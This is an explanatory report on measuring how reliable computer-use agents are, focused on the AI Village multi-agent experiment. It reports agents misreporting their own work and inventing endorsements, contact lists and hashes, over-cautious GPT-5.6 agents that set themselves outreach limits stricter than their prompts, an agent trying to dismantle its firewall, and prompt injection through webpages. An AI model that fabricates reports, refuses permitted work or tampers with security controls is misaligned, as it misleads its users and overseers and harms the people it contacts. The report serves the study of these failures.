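# Evaluating the reliability of language-model agents on open-ended computer tasks in shared environments

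## Agents, computers and what it means to be reliable

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, connected to software that repeatedly carries out the model's chosen action and returns the result. In computer use, the agent operates everyday software through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, or through a command line. To test such an agent, evaluators give it a computer and a goal, then determine whether it reached the goal and whether it would do so again.

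### The loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, documents one such loop. Its worked example is a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The developer's program sends the model this request with a list of 17 permitted actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing, scrolling and zooming in on part of the screen. Partway through the task, after receiving a screenshot of the desktop, the model outputs a sentence about opening the web browser and requests two actions: a left click 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top, then a new screenshot. The developer's program performs the click, captures the screen and sends the image back. The model chooses its next action based on the image, perhaps a click on the search bar followed by typing "pictures of cats". OpenAI's *Computer use*, the equivalent guide for the GPT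 models, describes the program's role as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

The cycle normally ends when the model replies without requesting an action, whether or not the task is complete. It also ends if the program reaches a preset number of turns. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step and state whether the step worked. If the model requests a click on a search bar and some typing at once, and the click fails, the program should skip the typing, since the text would go into whatever field was active.

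### Scaffold and memory

The scaffold, which some developers call the harness, is the software around the model that supplies its prompt, tools and memory. At each turn, the model works only from its prompt, whose maximum length is called the context window. Hours of screenshots, messages and past actions exceed that length.

Most scaffolds for long work therefore include written notes. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith describes how this works in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a group chat. After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down whatever it wants to keep and appends this to its earlier notes. The agent then starts a new session with the notes, but not the detailed record, in its prompt. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. It may recover a lost fact from another agent's message, an old project file or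 a search of the history, but it may not. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that stops recording that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. A two-minute test would be unlikely to catch this, because the agent finishes before it has to rely on its notes.

A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results on a standard set of short desktop tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.1% of them by itself in March 2026, and 81.5% in May inside a scaffold from another company, Pointer. Pointer's scaffold also let the model run code, so we cannot attribute all of the nine-point gain to better prompts and memory. Scores also depend heavily on the step limit. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 62.9% with a limit of 100.

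The effect is not always so large. Binksmith reports that a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 ran in the Village for four months in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and seemed about as competent as the first, though this is an impression and was not measured. Both scaffolds were general-purpose, and scaffolds built for a single domain can help far more. For example, developers have built scaffolds for playing Pokémon with tools that provide information so the model doesn't have to read the game screen, but this makes it hard to tell how much of the success is due to the programmer.

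### Clicking and typing commands

An agent can rename three tracks in an audio editor by finding each track's menu on the screen, or by issuing text commands that change the names directly. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a theoretical treatment of agents as control systems, says that screenshots carry more information, while command output is cleaner and often includes a code showing whether the command worked. It adds that commands tend to have larger effects and are harder to undo.

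Whether agents do better by clicking or by typing commands depends heavily on what the commands can do. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of agent the same 440 desktop tasks, starting states and final checks. The best clicking agent, on GPT-5.4, passed 59.1%, and the best command-line agent, on the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. But the command-line agents had to use a ready-made library of commands for each application, and the library had gaps. When the researchers filled these gaps, using the final checks as a guide, the pass rate rose to 69.3%, a figure they treat as an upper bound. In a sample of 80 failures by clicking agents, 61.3% came from mishandling a sequence of operations, for instance by missing a confirmation or stopping early, and the rest came from not finding the right control.

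Commands are also faster than clicks. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 141 seconds per task with commands and scripts and 622 seconds with clicks, although the clicking agents passed more tasks.

The difference in accuracy between agents using a browser and agents using code tools has since become small on routine office work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), published in December by a firm that tests AI models, covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The top models scored two or three points higher with code tools instead of the browser. Code tools made a larger difference to cost, reducing the price of an Opus attempt from $2.90 to $0.94.

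### Shared environments and open-ended tasks

In all of those comparisons, each agent worked on a computer that nobody else was using. In a shared environment, several agents, or agents and people, can read and change the same chats, files, accounts or websites. The loop works as before, but other agents or people can also change what appears on the agent's screen.

Agents receive messages while they work. Some change the task, some are mistaken and some are hostile. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds on a webpage or in an image even when they conflict with the user's instructions. OpenAI advises developers to treat emails, chats and documents as untrusted, and to accept only the user's direct instructions as permission. This rule is harder to apply in a group chat than with a single user and a single agent, because another agent's message may be a legitimate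 part of the job.

Shared files carry mistakes from one agent to the next. If one agent misreads a receipt and enters the wrong amount in a shared spreadsheet, a second agent that opens the spreadsheet sees nothing to mark the amount as wrong. It may summarize the spreadsheet accurately and still report the wrong amount. This also complicates measurement, because an agent's output may be wrong due to another agent's mistake.

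Agents can also affect people who never agreed to take part. Anyone who receives an agent's email spends time on it, and resetting the test machine can't restore that time. Binksmith's team found that its agents often overestimated how much recipients would gain, so it requires the agents to get approval before contacting strangers.

An open-ended task is a goal with no fixed path and no complete list of what counts as success. "Fill in the June total in cell C5, then save" is at the closed end of the range. Organising a park cleanup, one of the goals in the AI Village, is near the open end because it is unclear how many volunteers would be enough, or whether a well-attended event that annoyed the neighbours should count. The term is also used more loosely. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls its desktop tasks open-ended because they can involve any application. The agent can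 choose how to do each task, but a script determines whether it succeeded.

### Capability and reliability

Suppose a bakery tries out two delivery drivers. The first can find any address in the city, but about one morning in ten leaves an order on the wrong doorstep, rarely the same one twice, and reports the round as complete. The second knows only the streets near the shop, delivers there correctly every day, and hands back any order for an address further away. Although the first driver can do more, the bakery can stop checking only the second driver's work.

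Capability here means what an agent can do at least sometimes, under good conditions. Reliability means how consistently it does so across repeated attempts and small changes in conditions, and how predictable and limited its failures are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that either can be high while the other is low, and that an average success rate does not distinguish them. An agent that always fails the same tasks can have the same average as one that fails at random, and a formatting error lowers the average as much as a deleted file. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

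The simplest remedy is to repeat the test. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent may complete a task once and fail the next time with nothing changed. It therefore uses pass^k, which measures how often an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task.

In Artificial Analysis's office tasks, many of the agents' failures were consistent. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt, which a user could in principle learn to expect. The agents' own reports were much less helpful. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with the agent reporting the work as done and mentioning no limitations. A very high average score does not save the user much checking if the agent also reports its flawed work as done.

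### Judging whether a run succeeded

Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, score an agent by the state of the computer after the agent stops. In a spreadsheet task, for example, a script opens the saved file and checks whether cell C5 holds the right total and the other cells are unchanged. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different checking functions for OSWorld, including one that checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser. The agent can take any route, and the same final state always gets the same score.

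A script can misjudge outcomes that its writer did not foresee. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route, but the script checks only the waypoints, so a driving route would pass. Scripts also fail runs that should pass, often enough to measure. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

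The reviewers concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it. In another 4.7%, the task itself was broken. For example, one agent was marked as failing after correctly listing five book recommendations, and another task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs on WorkArena, where scripts read records in business software, but found five in 23 runs on WebArena, where answer matching rejected acceptable replies. The sample contained only recorded failures, so the reviewers could not estimate how many recorded successes were false. Without that estimate, it is unclear whether the benchmarks' overall scores are too low.

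When a script cannot determine whether an agent succeeded, a model or a human expert can grade the output. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, already used GPT-4 to grade some answers, so that "2h58min" and "2:58" would both count. There may be little alternative for an edited image or a tactful email. But the grader can be wrong too, and Dong and colleagues insist that every model judge is a measuring instrument that itself needs validation. A grader that sees only the finished product will also fail to notice when the agent used a method the user had forbidden.

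Evaluators can also read the trajectory, the full record of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions. This is slow and requires logs that include the screenshots, but it can distinguish a bad plan from a misplaced click, and an agent's failure from a website that was down. Models can do some of this reading. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses model judges, grounded in some 67,000 human annotations, to decide which subgoals the agent met. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% under this procedure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. A careful reading is often the best evidence available for open-ended work, where nobody could write a complete checklist in advance.

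### From short tasks to live settings

The early benchmarks suited final-state checks because their tasks were short and self-contained. Zhou and colleagues' WebArena (2023) had 812 tasks on self-hosted imitations of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system. The best agent at the time, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of them, and people completed 78.24%. OSWorld followed in April 2024 with 369 desktop tasks, of which the best model completed 12.24% and people 72.36%. The research group behind OSWorld released a repaired version in July 2025, announced in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). By August 2026, the results that Yutori reproduces had Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best scaffold, which could also run code, at 90.2%. The median task in the original OSWorld takes a person roughly two minutes, so a high score doesn't show how well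 an agent handles tasks that take hours. *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, raised the median to about 1.6 hours. By then, other researchers were already running agents outside sealed test machines. The agents of the AI Village have worked every weekday since 1 April 2025 with access to the internet, email accounts and one another.

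## The AI Village: a public experiment with agents in one group chat

AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, runs the AI Village, where anyone can watch the agents' screens live and read their chat, notes and reasoning. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming whatever they did. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* says the Village began as a trial of that format with four agents. The Village has produced a record, now well over a year long, of agents pursuing goals such as raising money or finding readers, but it has no scoring script.

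### How the Village runs

Each agent has its own Linux computer and can install any program on it. Each also has its own Google account with email and documents. The Google account works as a login on many other sites, and agents have used it to join Twitter, the newsletter service Substack, and Printful, which prints T-shirts to order. Each agent also has an account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, where the agents keep their projects.

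At every turn, the prompt contains a description of the agent's situation and tools, its notes, the latest chat messages and its own recent actions. Binksmith explains that when an agent searches the Village's history for something missing from its notes, it asks a question about a range of dates, and another model answers from the chat transcript. Agents make little use of this history. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that agents write guides for newcomers without pointing newcomers to them, and compile lists of lessons but later relearn the same lessons.

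A member of staff sets each goal with a message in the chat, and the scaffold repeats it in the prompt. In 2025 a goal lasted one to four weeks, and by mid-2026 there was usually a new one every Monday. Some goals are joint projects, others are contests, and in some weeks the agents choose their own. Staff then stay mostly silent. In a 20-hour week they typically sent one to four more messages, for instance to fix a technical fault or clear up a reasonable confusion about the set-up. When agents wander far from the goal, staff sometimes call them back but often let them continue to see where it leads.

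### From four agents to 27

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o started in April 2025, working two hours each weekday. The working day grew to three hours on 18 July and four on 22 October, according to AI Digest's timeline of the project. In July 2026 it grew to eight. By late August, 27 agents, each running a different model, shared the main Village, according to *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, a post by the project's team. Another 11 worked in a side Village that is open to people.

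The team adds leading models as companies release them and rarely removes one. It retired Grok 4, which could not use the scaffold's tools, and eventually o3, which had given the other agents false information for months.

Once the Village had more than 15 agents, the team usually split the chat into two rooms. The room named #best held the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model, and #rest held the other agents. Binksmith says the split let the strongest agents work undistracted by weaker ones and let the team compare the two groups. The comparison is confounded because an agent in #rest had weaker colleagues as well as, in most cases, a weaker model. The team doesn't always use the split. In early December 2026, according to one agent's notes reproduced in AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, that agent was in a single general room and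 the other rooms were empty.

### What the agents achieved in 2025

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (February 2026) is the fullest account of the first nine months. It covers 16 goals and 19 models. Five of the goals had results that are easy to count.

| Goal | When | Result | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise money for a charity | April–May | $1,984 | Viewers advised in the chat and were the main donors |
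| Celebrate a story with 100 people in person | May–June | 23 guests | Viewers advised in the chat |
| Run competing merchandise stores | June–July | About $200 in sales | Viewers advised until the chat closed, and some were customers |
| Run an experiment on human subjects | September | 39 participants, no control condition | Staff stopped agents from misleading participants about pay and ethics approval |
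| Write newsletters on Substack | Late 2025 | 98 subscribers in a week for the most popular | Viewers were among the readers |

On 18 June 2025, people met in Dolores Park in San Francisco to perform an interactive science-fiction story. The event took almost five weeks to organize and drew about a quarter of the intended crowd. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* credits the agents with creating the story, slides, website, sign-up form and feedback survey, and with recruiting the host.

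The agents ran an experiment on how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. Recruiting 39 strangers was an achievement for a computer program, but the study had no control condition, so the agents could not tell whether personality made any difference. According to the timeline, they needed 126 responses and never put the conditions they meant to test into the survey.

A Claude model writes the timeline's summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors. One summary describes Claude Opus 4 quickly completing more than 50 tests that the agents had designed for themselves. Tekofsky reports that Opus 4 claimed to have completed that many but had done only a fraction of them. The summary appears to have repeated the agent's inflated count.

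### Where people helped, and where they stepped in

For the first months, anyone watching could write in the group chat. Viewers helped stuck agents get moving again, and one told Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the address on its thank-you email to donors was invented. Viewers also distracted the agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet watched cat videos at a visitor's request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave maths lessons in Spanish. During the merchandise contest, according to the timeline, pranksters told the agents stories about a boom in squirrel-themed products.

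The team closed the chat in the summer of 2025. Tekofsky places this midway through the merchandise contest, which ended in mid-July, while Binksmith gives August. Binksmith writes that the models could by then act without close guidance, and that the team wanted to be sure any strategy it saw was the agents' own. Some outside influence remained. The agents still read websites and could receive email, and many of the people who bought their merchandise or read their newsletters already followed the Village.

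Messages from the agents to people outside the Village caused more trouble. In late 2025, Claude agents sent charities and others emails that contained invented claims. Over the holidays, staff asked the agents to perform acts of kindness, and some people who received unsolicited thank-you emails considered them spam. The team first told the agents not to send unsolicited messages, and later built a tool for requesting permission. An agent enters the recipient and the text, and a staff member approves the message only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Replies need no approval, and neither do messages to AI agents outside the Village. Since that change, the outcome of any campaign aimed at people depends partly on which messages staff approve.

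### Early and late models of 2025

Tekofsky compares models from early 2025 with successors from the same company. OpenAI's o3 regularly dropped the assigned goal to work on spreadsheets, and made plans that relied on a phone or a budget it did not have. GPT-5.2 had done neither, but by the end of the year it had spent less than seven weeks in the Village, compared with several months for o3. It joined after GPT-5.1, which arrived in mid-November. GPT-5, released between o3 and GPT-5.2, worked on spreadsheets for weeks.

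Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave up in apparent despair. Gemini 3 Pro kept going through setbacks but failed in odd ways. With the goal of an empty inbox, it archived every email at once, which met the wording of the goal but left the emails unanswered. During a chess game, its reasoning described a human who was operating its computer, slowing down and in need of coffee.

The Claude comparison is the only one with numbers. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8. When the agents built an online museum of 2025, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and 3.7 Sonnet made 8. Because both agents worked on the same goals in the same weeks, differences in the task or the running hours cannot explain the gap. But the figures measure pace rather than quality. The tournament's only checkmates came from agents that let Stockfish, a chess program, choose their moves. Of the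 museum's at least 52 exhibits, only 6 were visible from its public front page, according to the AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Create a digital museum of 2025*.

Tekofsky concludes that the late-2025 agents were more truthful and stayed on task longer, though they often became less effective once they had done the obvious things.

### Misclicks mistaken for bugs

In the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a single product. It kept clicking in the wrong place, concluded that the software was broken, and recorded the supposed faults in its notes. Those notes were in its prompt when it missed another button, so it took the new failure as further evidence that the software was broken. Eventually it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI", and staff intervened to fix its computer and persuade it to change its mind.

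Checking a screenshot after every step, as Anthropic advises, would not have been enough here. The screen showed Gemini that nothing had happened, but a missed click and a broken button can look the same in a screenshot. To tell them apart, an agent has to try something else, such as locating the button again or using the keyboard.

Other agents made the same mistake, and Gemini's complaints led some of them to doubt their own computers. In September 2025, agents abandoned a debating contest to catalogue bugs, and according to the timeline, 48% of the bugs they reported could not be reproduced. The other 52% may also include false reports, since a second agent can miss the same button. In December, agents catalogued bugs again until a staff member told them that most were user error, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025).

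Gemini 2.5 Pro still had the problem in mid-2026, after more than 1,427 hours in the Village. By then it had written a manifesto offering proof of a "hostile, intelligent adversary" in the system. AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, from July, reports that staff asked the other agents to help. Several told Gemini that it might be wrong, and others talked it out of dismantling its computer's firewall. When Gemini stopped tampering, it found that everything worked. The exchange took nine minutes, and the correction was still in Gemini's notes a week later. Gemini resumed work on the Village's goals but was no better at them, because it was still misclicking, and it now blamed bugs instead of an adversary.

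Correcting the notes changed what the agent believed about its failures but did not fix their cause. The scaffold partly addresses the cause with instructions for Gemini agents to look up a button's coordinates using a special tool before every click, and never to click and type in the same turn.

### Goals and models in 2026

In February 2026 the agents had to adopt a park and get it cleaned. They searched public complaint records and picked one park in the Bronx and one in San Francisco. The first clean-up they could document was in Philadelphia, where a volunteer who had read their articles cleaned a park, according to the AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*. That counts as success only if the goal was to get any park cleaned, rather than the ones they chose.

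That spring the team repeated the charity goal with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, judges their work, which included several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, more impressive than the previous year's. She thinks donations fell mainly because viewers could no longer join in and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty.

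The agents' choices probably contributed as well. They directed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which were unlikely to donate. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Kozobarich adds that the agents put more work into proving that the donation link was genuine than into reaching donors, though the rules against contacting strangers also limited their outreach. Nobody has measured how much each factor reduced donations.

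A week of running YouTube channels in May began with a similar flood, with the agents uploading so many videos on the first day that a member of staff told them to stop. They then reviewed one another's work, according to AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scene-by-scene critiques, and GPT-5.5 published nothing all week because of concerns about quality.

For a goal reported in July, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 had to create their own leader by fine-tuning an open model, which means training it further on new examples. According to AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, they chose a very small model and started with 35 examples, where hundreds or thousands would be normal. The resulting model could send a chat message but couldn't use any other tool. On the third day, staff told the agents to use the most capable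 model available, and they trained a copy of Kimi K2.6 on 22 examples. This new leader proposed a dashboard of Village statistics, and the group spent 20 hours building a working version.

The post contrasts this with the 2025 experiment, for which agents planned 90 conditions that would have needed more than 200 participants and a laboratory. The older agents attempted far more than they could do, whereas the newer ones did as little as the instructions allowed.

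Two agents that joined in July 2026 were much more cautious. GPT-5.6 Terra's goal was to get as many views as possible for a YouTube channel, but it decided not to upload or promote anything without a specific reason. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra* reports that when staff asked why it spent 95% of its time paused, the agent agreed that pauses should be temporary, then went back to pausing. GPT-5.6 Luna was meant to build relationships with agents outside the Village, but it contacted six projects once each, got no replies and never followed up. A Claude model wrote both accounts, but the team's own August post supports their main point, that the GPT-5.6 agents imposed stricter limits on their outreach than their prompts did.

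Both agents did better with narrower work. In November, while reviewing entries in a census of AI agents, they found ten posts credited to the wrong agents. The goal for the first days of December was "Maximize your own joy", and Luna's notes still included an instruction to stay silent unless someone addressed it by name with a specific request.

### What a single run can show

The Village runs one copy of each model, with one continuous set of notes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro blames its software, the cause could be the model itself or the months of complaints in its prompt. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would develop the same habit, but running a single copy can't show this. The crises of 2025 and 2026 aren't independent cases, because the agent had already been through the first when the second happened. Researchers could test this by starting several copies with blank notes and several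 with Gemini's notes, and giving them all the same store to set up.

The same doubt applies to the goal of training a leader. When asked what makes a good leader, separate copies of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash argued against micromanagement. The Village's agents, however, praised the leader they had trained, which issued orders in capital letters. Their long histories may have changed their preferences, but describing a good leader is also a different task from building one. The post reports a single run and does not settle the question.

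An agent's notes can also change when it rewrites them. Gemini 3.1 Pro once listed some discussion threads to avoid because the agents in them kept repeating themselves. When it condensed its notes, it turned this into a warning that the threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation". As Kozobarich describes the general problem, a summary tends to keep a conclusion and drop the doubts that came with it, and the agent then treats the conclusion as settled in its next session.

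The team almost never repeats a goal, and its two charity fundraisers are hard to compare because the models, the rules and the public had all changed between them. Chance can also affect the results of a single run. In March 2026 the agents built a video game while secret saboteurs, chosen each morning by dice, tried to slip references to eggs into it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded undetected, and four other models were caught. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never rolled the number needed to become saboteurs, as AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* points out, so the game cannot be used to rank the models at deception.

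A poor result might also come from the scaffold. The team checked this by running a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold, where it seemed about as competent. Binksmith infers that the Village scaffold is unlikely to limit models much compared with the best general-purpose alternatives. That is reasonable for Opus 4.5, although comparing one copy in each scaffold, without measurements, could easily miss a moderate difference. The comparison is weaker evidence about models that often misclick. Tekofsky notes that an agent able to send email through a direct software connection might struggle with Gmail's buttons, and that the Village's reliance on clicking was a particular handicap for the models of early 2025. Other agents can also worsen a good model's results, though in a few trials a single agent did about as well as the whole group.

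The team concedes most of this. Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs", which show that something can happen but not how often, and warns that another run might turn out entirely differently. Kozobarich likewise compares the Village to a field site rather than a controlled experiment.

A single example is enough for some decisions. One campaign of false emails was a good reason to require approval for outreach, even if such campaigns are rare. But before letting agents organise events unsupervised, a user would need to know how often they book the wrong date or invite guests to a venue they never reserved. Estimating that rate would take many runs of the same kind of task, not one successful event in a park.

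## False reports and shared mistakes in the AI Village

On 28 October 2025, during a two-week goal to reduce global poverty, agents in the AI Village began emailing charities about a website that Claude Opus 4.1 had built to help people find out which benefits they might be eligible for. According to the AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can*, the agents turned to email after Reddit blocked them, and wrote to more than 50 organisations that day. Only Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, replied, and it declined. Soon afterwards, agents told other charities that Heifer had validated the website, adopted it or started deploying it around the world.

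### From refusal to endorsement

Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (November 2025), traces the claim from email to email. Two Heifer representatives had turned the tool down, one in a reply to Opus 4.1 and the other in a reply to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 understood the reply it received, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach" and took this as a sign that someone there had reviewed the tool. The representative had written only that Heifer could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex.

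Sonnet 4.5 then told the group chat that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. It called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product. The other agents repeated the phrase and added claims of their own. Sonnet 4.5 told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, although o3 had run that test, and in another email it named Heifer's Senior Director as the tester. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two more charities were about to join. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had seemed the most truthful agent in the Village, invented praise from Heifer for the tool's potential in addiction recovery programmes.

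Opus 4.1 is the hardest case to explain. Its notes contained both its own record of the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof, yet after tens of emails it was describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Forgetting doesn't explain this, because the refusal was in the prompt each time Opus wrote. Tekofsky's best guess is a kind of doublethink, in which the model uses two contradictory statements without registering the conflict.

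The agents also made false claims when no colleague had misled them. In November the same four Claude agents promoted a daily word puzzle to games journalists and podcast hosts. Most of them were accurate at first but started to invent things after five to ten emails. Haiku 4.5 claimed that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game, Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers used it as a warm-up, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied testimonials from teachers who did not exist. Sonnet 4.5 invented things from the start, telling the makers of a gaming channel that it had followed them "for years".

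The drift makes it hard to compare the Claude agents with the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, but seven are too few to show that it would have stayed accurate over dozens. GPT-5 also sent seven, which repeated the Heifer claim and added invented endorsements, and these are enough to show that it had the problem.

### Three hundred emails and a late fix

Across the two campaigns, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, and most contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

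The agents reported much better figures. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, another AI-written summary, repeats their report that all 60 emails to healthcare organisations arrived and that 29% of the healthcare emails led to a click. The game had attracted about 25 visitors by the end. The poverty summary likewise repeats Sonnet 4.5's original mistake, that Heifer had "at least reviewed the screener". Notes to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the published archive of the experiment, help explain these errors. The model that writes the summaries does not see inside the agents' computer sessions, so it has little information beyond what the agents reported.

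Tekofsky's findings appeared on 21 November, but the agents could still write to strangers for another five weeks. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent an effusive thank-you note to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, after extracting his address from a public record of code changes. Pike responded furiously in public. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the agent's steps from the Village's logs. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes and that the fault lay in letting them email people without human review, whether or not the emails were true.

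The next day the team added an instruction to the agents' prompt not to send unsolicited email. Binksmith, in a reply that Willison quotes, conceded that the team should probably have done this during the poverty goal. Willison came to see that some instruction was unavoidable, because even if staff disabled the agents' email accounts, an agent with a browser could sign up for a new one elsewhere.

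The approval tool that the team later introduced does not guarantee that a message is true. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, an AI-written profile of the agent DeepSeek-V3.2 from late 2026, mentions an outreach email that the agent withdrew after staff had approved it, because the agent had noticed an overstated claim. To catch that claim themselves, staff would have had to check the email's facts as well as its tone and its value to the recipient.

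### Placeholders that turn into facts

The Heifer claim began with a real letter, but o3 often made things up without any source. When the Village team gave it a blank set of notes and asked it to open a Twitter account, it got stuck and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. When asked for a personal website under similar conditions, it invented a person called Alex Doe to put on it.

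A placeholder is harmless while it is labeled as one, but an agent may drop the label when it condenses its notes. For example, it might shorten "Twitter handle: @villagenews, invented, replace once the account exists" to "Twitter handle: @villagenews". In the next session, the agent would take this to mean that it has a Twitter account, and nothing in the notes would prompt it to check.

Tekofsky reports testing this idea by comparing how often different agents invented placeholder data and later forgot that it was fake. o3 did this a lot, and she calls it a habit that none of the others had. She gives no counts, so the size of the gap is unclear. o3's inventions were also unusually plausible. An agent is less likely to question a realistic email address than a name like "Jane Example", so o3's inventions would have been harder to spot once they were no longer labelled as fake.

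### The list of 93 people

Invented information does more harm when other agents act on it. In June 2025, while the agents were preparing their story event in San Francisco, o3 announced that they had a mailing list of 93 people, but no such list existed. According to AI Village, o3 then told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet took this as an instruction to create an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". It then looked as if the list had existed and someone had lost its contents.

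All four agents searched for the contact list for four days, although viewers repeatedly told them it had never existed. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A hash is a string of characters computed from a file's contents, so a file that does not exist cannot have one, but the hashes would have looked like technical proof to the other agents.

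Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the Village's helpdesk. Sonnet's version also had three venues the agents had contacted, and o3 added local media outlets. Five days before the event, Binksmith told the agents that one of them had probably made the story up and that all of them had then written it into their notes.

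Tekofsky estimates that every agent spent more than eight hours on the search, which fits four days of the two-hour sessions the Village then ran. She blames sycophantic agreement, meaning that the agents accepted a colleague's statement instead of questioning it. Their notes made this worse, because each agent recorded the list separately and the four sets of notes then seemed to confirm it, although all four were based on a single message from o3. The failed search also could not show whether the list was lost or had never existed, since it would find nothing in either case.

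Some evidence suggests that the agents rarely refused each other's requests. AI Digest's *o3* counts 192 requests that o3 made of other agents, which agreed to 96% and followed through on 71%. In turn, o3 agreed to all 51 requests it received. These were requests for work, not claims of fact, and a helpful colleague should accept most of them. But a group that turns down only about one request in 25 will usually accept one that rests on a false premise.

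The agents could correct each other when they looked at the original data. During preparations for the same event, viewers pushed for a vote on whether o3 should remain leader, and o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted the votes and found 9 of the 13 against o3. The agents could not check the mailing list this way because there was no original to consult.

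Following another agent is not always a mistake, because the shared chat spread useful discoveries as easily as it had spread the mailing list. When the agents competed to finish computer games, they announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher. In repeat runs without the chat, each agent stayed with the first game it had tried.

### Work reported but not done

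Other false reports concerned the agents' own work. In the merchandise contest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up an Instagram page and a Google landing page for its store. A fan pointed out that it had done none of this. When the agents tested themselves on tasks they had designed, the same model claimed to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots, though it had no robot and had run no tests. Claude Opus 4 built only the front page of an application, tried it out, gave up, and then reported success and claimed several features that did not exist.

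In August 2025 the agents competed to finish as many games as possible in a week. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong, but Tekofsky found that it had never matched a pair of tiles. The AI-written summary on AI Digest's timeline nevertheless calls Opus 4.1 the likely winner of the week, partly for finishing a game of mahjong solitaire. Anyone who relied on that summary would rank the models wrongly.

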